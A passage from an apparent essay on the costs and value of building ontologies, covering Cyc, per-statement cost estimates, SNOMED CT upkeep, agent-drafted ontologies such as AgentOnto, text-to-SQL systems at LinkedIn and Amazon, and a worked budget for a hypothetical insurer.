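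Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, and four statements are too few to estimate an error rate. But the experiment shows that a person can read a translation, approve it and miss a serious error. Running the translation on cases with known outcomes is a better test than reading it. For the blood sample law, a reviewer could test the same traffic stop with dates in March 2017 and March 2018 and check that the answer changes. Another of the three wrong translations contradicted a note in its own test, so comparing the two would have revealed the error. This work is expensive because the reviewer must understand both the law and the code.

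### Terms that courts have to settle

Even a perfect translation leaves some questions open. Legislators use words like "reasonable", which lawyers call open-textured, because they can't foresee every case, and they rely on courts to decide what the words require. Rule r2 contains such a term, since people can disagree about whether a delay "would endanger the investigation". If a programmer defines such a delay as one of more than an hour, the software will give clear answers, but the one-hour limit comes from the programmer, not the law. This is a strong objection to the claim that an ontology can settle what a statute means.

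This objection is much weaker against ontologies that describe documents. The prosecutor and the driver's lawyer may disagree about the danger of delay, but both can agree on which wording was in force in March 2017, when it changed and which other sections it mentions. A system can record all of this without defining the disputed term. De Martim similarly has the tools retrieve wording, dates and sources, and leaves weighing authorities and resolving conflicts between rules to the agent and, when the stakes are high, to people.

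Formal rules can also leave an open term undefined. The software can then prompt a lawyer to decide, for example, whether delay would have endangered the investigation, record the answer and apply the remaining rules. The reasoning is then easy to trace, but the lawyer's answer may decide the whole case.

A system can't always select the right version of a law on its own. If a more lenient criminal law applies to earlier acts, someone must first judge which law is more lenient. A court can also change how a provision applies without changing its wording, and a graph that contains only statutes would not show the change. Prior and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to common-law countries, where court decisions make much of the law. A research system there must track which decisions still stand as well as which wording was in force.

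## The cost of building an ontology first

Turning one statute into rules takes expert time, and reviewers still miss errors. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down all kinds of everyday knowledge as formal statements. He wanted people to build the ontology first and machines to learn from text afterwards, and Cyc is probably the largest test of that order so far.

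*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the statements the team wrote: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Textbooks leave such things out because every reader knows them.

Lenat thought computers couldn't learn language without common-sense knowledge. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Lenat argued that word statistics couldn't settle such cases, so people would have to write about a million axioms by hand. He thought Cyc could then learn the rest by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. He also suggested Cyc could serve as a standard ontology for the web and electronic commerce, which is an early version of the precondition claim.

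The work was slow because each statement needed judgment. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes an ontologist reading about a horse that enters a barn while "its head" is still wet. To explain why the head is the horse's, the ontologist records that horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist then generalises this to animals, looks for exceptions and chooses the contexts in which it holds. Cycorp, the company that built Cyc, tried larger teams and found that they usually produced less in total, partly because their work became less coherent.

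The original estimate for Cyc was 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, according to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025). By 2017, the project had taken about 1,000 person-years and contained 21 million axioms and rules. Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years by 2023. In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever achieved general intelligence.

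Language models now work out who "they" refers to without hand-written axioms, so Lenat was wrong that common sense had to be built by hand first. Companies may still need to define their own terms by hand. Millions of passages on the web imply that people eat while awake, but the web doesn't contain an insurer's private definition of "total loss".

### What one statement costs

In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) estimated the cost of a single statement in several knowledge graphs. For Cyc, he simply divided the total development cost, about $120 million, by the 21 million statements.

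The cost of Freebase was harder to estimate because volunteers wrote much of it and nobody recorded their hours. Paulheim assumed adding a statement to Freebase took as long as adding a sentence to Wikipedia. Volunteers had spent an estimated 41 million hours on the English Wikipedia by April 2011, when it had about 3.6 million articles with an average of 36 sentences each. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that comes to roughly $2.25 a sentence.

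Most of the cost of an automatically extracted graph is programming. To estimate that cost, Paulheim counted the lines of code, assumed how many lines a programmer writes in an hour, and multiplied the hours by a salary.

| Graph | Source of the statements | Estimated cost per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Experts write axioms | $5.71 |
| Freebase | Volunteers add facts | $2.25 |
| NELL | Software reads web pages | about 14 cents |
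| DBpedia | Software extracts facts from Wikipedia | about 2 cents |
| YAGO | Software combines Wikipedia with a dictionary database | about 1 cent |

The figures for DBpedia and YAGO are low partly because they exclude the time that volunteers spent writing Wikipedia.

The statements also differ in value, because most of Cyc's are general rules and most of DBpedia's are single facts. Lenat and Marcus give the example of telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse. Covering every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things would take about 100 million statements, which would cost $571 million at $5.71 each. The team instead wrote one rule that treats any two groups in the biological classification as disjoint unless one contains the other. A low cost per statement can therefore be a sign that an ontology is badly designed and needs too many statements.

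### Keeping a standard up to date

A standard ontology also costs money after people have built it. Member countries pay for SNOMED CT through fees that depend on national wealth. SNOMED International's *2025 Membership Joining Fee* lists $2,538,817 for China, $321,967 for Brazil and $442 for Bhutan. SNOMED CT has over 350,000 concepts, so Brazil's fee is about 92 cents per concept, far less than Brazil would spend writing its own.

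That money buys members a terminology that keeps changing. SNOMED International now releases an international edition every month, up from two a year. It also agrees on a work programme with its members each year, as its *2025 Annual Work Plan* explains.

When an ontology changes, other organisations have to update the work that depends on it. The US National Library of Medicine, for example, maintains a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM, so that a hospital can record a finding in SNOMED CT and bill for it in ICD-10-CM. A change to either system can make part of the map wrong. Each hospital also has to match its local codes to the standard, and the membership fee doesn't cover that work.

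### Arguments against building first

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, argued in the 2005 essay *Ontology is Overrated* that formal categories work well only when the field is small and stable, the things in it have clear boundaries, and the people using the categories are experts. The web meets none of these conditions, so Shirky preferred to let users attach whatever labels they liked. The conditions are easier to meet for laboratory tests or insurance claims, where trained staff already use fixed categories.

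In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira accepted that people had written ontologies for the important easy cases, but thought that covering the many rarer concepts would cost too much. One project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook. The researchers had seen simple models with a huge amount of text outperform elaborate models with less, in tasks such as translation. They also pointed out that a company that leads its market may not want a common ontology that helps its competitors.

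The success of language models supports their general view, but there are two good replies. One is that many users can share the cost of a standard. If *n* organisations exchange data and each has its own vocabulary, they need a mapping for every pair:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Twenty hospitals that map their records directly to each other's need 190 mappings, one for each pair. With a shared vocabulary, each hospital needs one, so the total is 20. For two hospitals the standard takes more work than a direct mapping, and for three it takes the same amount. The reduction for larger groups is a strong argument for standards in health care, where many organisations exchange records. It doesn't apply to an insurer whose agent answers questions only about the insurer's own data.

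The other reply is that data can't show which of two definitions an organisation has chosen. Suppose an insurer's staff ran 1,000 queries for total loss last year, and 900 left out expenses. If the finance director decided last week that total loss includes expenses, the most common formula in the data is now wrong. A model can find both formulas, but it can't tell which one the director chose if nobody has recorded the decision. This reply shows that someone has to record the decision, but not that the record has to be formal.

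### An ontology that a model drafts and revises

Language models have made it much cheaper to write an ontology. The drafts for UniProt, for example, cost less than a dollar each. In *AgentOnto*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) go further and have an agent write a company's ontology, use it and revise it. Three of the five authors work at Omaha AIGC, a company in Shanghai.

AgentOnto reads a company's database, business documents and examples of past analyses. From these, a model writes an ontology with three parts:

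- the business entities and the relations between them
- the definition of each metric and the conditions for using it
- mappings from these terms to tables and columns

Each entry records its supporting evidence. When a user asks a question, the model writes a plan in the ontology's terms. Software checks the plan and then turns it into a database query. The agent can also ask the user to clarify the question or reply that the data isn't enough to answer it.

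Pan and colleagues tested AgentOnto on 606 requests about two public datasets, one on economic development and the other on air quality in the United States. It handled 87.5% correctly, averaged over the two datasets. The best of four other systems scored 55.0% with the same language model.

Some of that gap comes from AgentOnto's ability to decline requests. About a quarter of the requests were ambiguous or impossible to answer, and the other systems nearly always returned a result anyway. A system that answered every request could have scored at most about 75%.

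A separate comparison used a fixed ontology and shows more clearly where the gain came from:

| What the model had | Correct | Returned results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema in the prompt | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| Business documents in the prompt | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| Ontology in the prompt | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Ontology used to plan, check and build the query | 95.9% | 5.5% |

Compared with using the documents, putting the ontology in the prompt helped a lot on air quality but scored slightly lower on economic development, at 43.6% against 45.4%. The large improvement came when software used the ontology to check plans and build queries. Like the results for dbt's semantic layer, this is good evidence for definitions that software can execute, but not for an industry standard, because AgentOnto's ontologies are local to each database.

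The quality of the ontology's first draft made little difference. An ontology written with a single prompt produced a score only about two percentage points lower than one built with AgentOnto's more careful method, which averaged 68.6% correct answers. The complete system also generated eight practice questions and used them to correct the ontology before the test. This may explain much of the rise to 87.5%, although Pan and colleagues didn't test the practice step separately.

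Mappings were essential. Two methods that wrote definitions without mapping them to the database led to correct answers 16% to 22% of the time, and a method that produced only mappings did slightly worse.

### Correcting the ontology in use

When a user reports an error and someone confirms it, AgentOnto changes the relevant entry and reruns two sets of questions. The answers to the first set should change, and the answers to the second should stay the same. The system keeps the change only if both sets pass.

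Pan and colleagues tested the effect of 22 corrections to the air quality ontology. The agent got 1 of 29 affected questions right with the old ontology and all 29 with the updated one. An agent that received the corrections as ordinary text got 26 right, so most of the benefit came from the new information itself, regardless of its format.

The text version also changed some previously correct answers, while AgentOnto preserved all of them. But the agent with the old ontology also lost about a quarter of its correct answers, because the model gave different output the second time. The difference in stability may therefore come more from how AgentOnto runs queries than from how it stores corrections.

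A consumer goods manufacturer also uses AgentOnto. In one week, users from 15 customer accounts held 144 sessions with it. All 106 requests for totals or averages returned some data, compared with 84% in earlier tests, but that data could still be wrong. In a more useful controlled test, the agent passed 20 of 24 tasks, then all 24 after an update added a missing rule for calculating market share across price bands. The manufacturer later added a second product line within a day. Pan and colleagues don't report how many hours its staff spent confirming definitions, which is the figure another company would most need.

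### Learning from past queries

Companies also have a record of how their analysts use the data. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn chatbot that uses this record to answer data questions. LinkedIn has millions of tables, many of which overlap. The team built a knowledge graph from table schemas, internal wikis, code and past queries, and most of it updates every week. Past queries show which tables are popular, how analysts join them and which groups of tables each team uses.

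A term like "click-through rate" means one thing to the team that sends notifications and another to the team that runs search, so a single company-wide definition would be wrong for at least one of them. The chatbot can instead use a person's team and past queries to guess which tables are relevant.

Staff still supply much of the meaning by writing descriptions of popular tables, marking the tables they recommend, and adding explanations through the chatbot. Reviewers judged 53% of the chatbot's answers on an internal test to be correct or close to correct. It used models that are now old, so a newer version would probably score higher. The chatbot had over 300 weekly users, and it shows them the query and its assumptions so they can check both.

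*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes a project at Amazon that started with only about 500,000 logged queries and no documentation. Employees ask about "approved time-off requests", but the relevant table has a name like `f_pto_agg`. For each table, a language model read queries that used it, described what the table seemed to contain, and listed the business terms connected with it. It also extracted 1,847 ways of joining the tables. When an employee asks a question, the system matches its terms to tables and joins them in the usual ways.

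Two data engineers compared the new system's queries with those of a simpler system that chose tables by textual similarity. They preferred the new system's query 70% of the time and the simpler system's 10% of the time. The test had only 35 questions, 25 of them written by a language model, and it didn't measure how many answers were correct.

Akgül and colleagues also tested their system on a public benchmark. The benchmark has no query logs, so they built the graph from its schema files instead. Their system's queries ran without an error 95.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the simpler system. On questions with one clear answer, a language model judge preferred the human expert's query 65% of the time and the system's 26%.

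Past queries are a good source for joins, because an analyst who joins two tables incorrectly will often notice. They are a weaker source for definitions, because an outdated formula still runs without an error. They also contain little information about rarely used data. The Amazon system covered 240 frequently used tables out of thousands.

### A budget for one insurer

The following budget is for a hypothetical insurer that wants an ontology of 200 terms for its claims and policies. It assumes that each term needs ten statements, that staff time costs $100 an hour, and that departments disagree about 40 of the terms.

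| Work | By hand | With a model | Sourced figures | Assumed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $11,400 | $2,000 | $5.71 a statement by hand; under $1 for a model's draft | 2,000 statements; 20 hours to review the model's draft |
| Agreeing on definitions | $40,000 | $40,000 | None | Five people spend two hours on each of 40 terms |
| Mapping to data | $32,400 | $12,400 | An expert matches 115 simple terms in three hours | 160 simple terms; 40 hard ones, at eight hours each by hand or three with a model |
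| **Total to build** | **$83,800** | **$54,400** | | |
| Upkeep per year | $16,800 | $10,900 | None | One fifth of the cost of building |

The sourced figures come from other settings. The $5.71 is Paulheim's estimate for Cyc, and the other two are from the protein study, where the three hours of matching didn't reduce false alarms. Most of the total depends on assumptions, so a real company should replace them with its own numbers.

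With a model's help, drafting an ontology takes almost no effort apart from the review. Mapping also takes less effort because the model can suggest which columns match a term, but someone who knows the data still has to check hard cases like the `agent_id` column.

Agreeing on definitions costs the same in both columns, so its share of the building cost rises from 48% to 74% with a model. A model could help people prepare by finding every formula for total loss in the company's queries and showing where they differ. If that halved the length of the meetings, the insurer would save another $20,000. The departments would still have to choose a formula, because each one may suit the people who use it. If they disagreed about ten terms instead of 40, agreement would cost $10,000 and make up 41% of the building cost with a model.

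A free industry standard that covered all 200 terms would once have saved this insurer $11,400 in drafting, but it would save at most $2,000 now that a model can do the drafting. The insurer would still have to map the standard to its own tables. The standard could save much more by settling some of the 40 disputes, but only if the departments accepted its definitions for their own work.

The insurer also doesn't have to spend the whole amount before it uses an agent. If the first questions involve only ten of the disputed terms, it can settle those for $10,000 and leave the other 30 until someone needs them. A later definition could change answers that people already rely on, so the insurer would need to keep a set of old questions with approved answers and rerun them after every change, as AgentOnto does.
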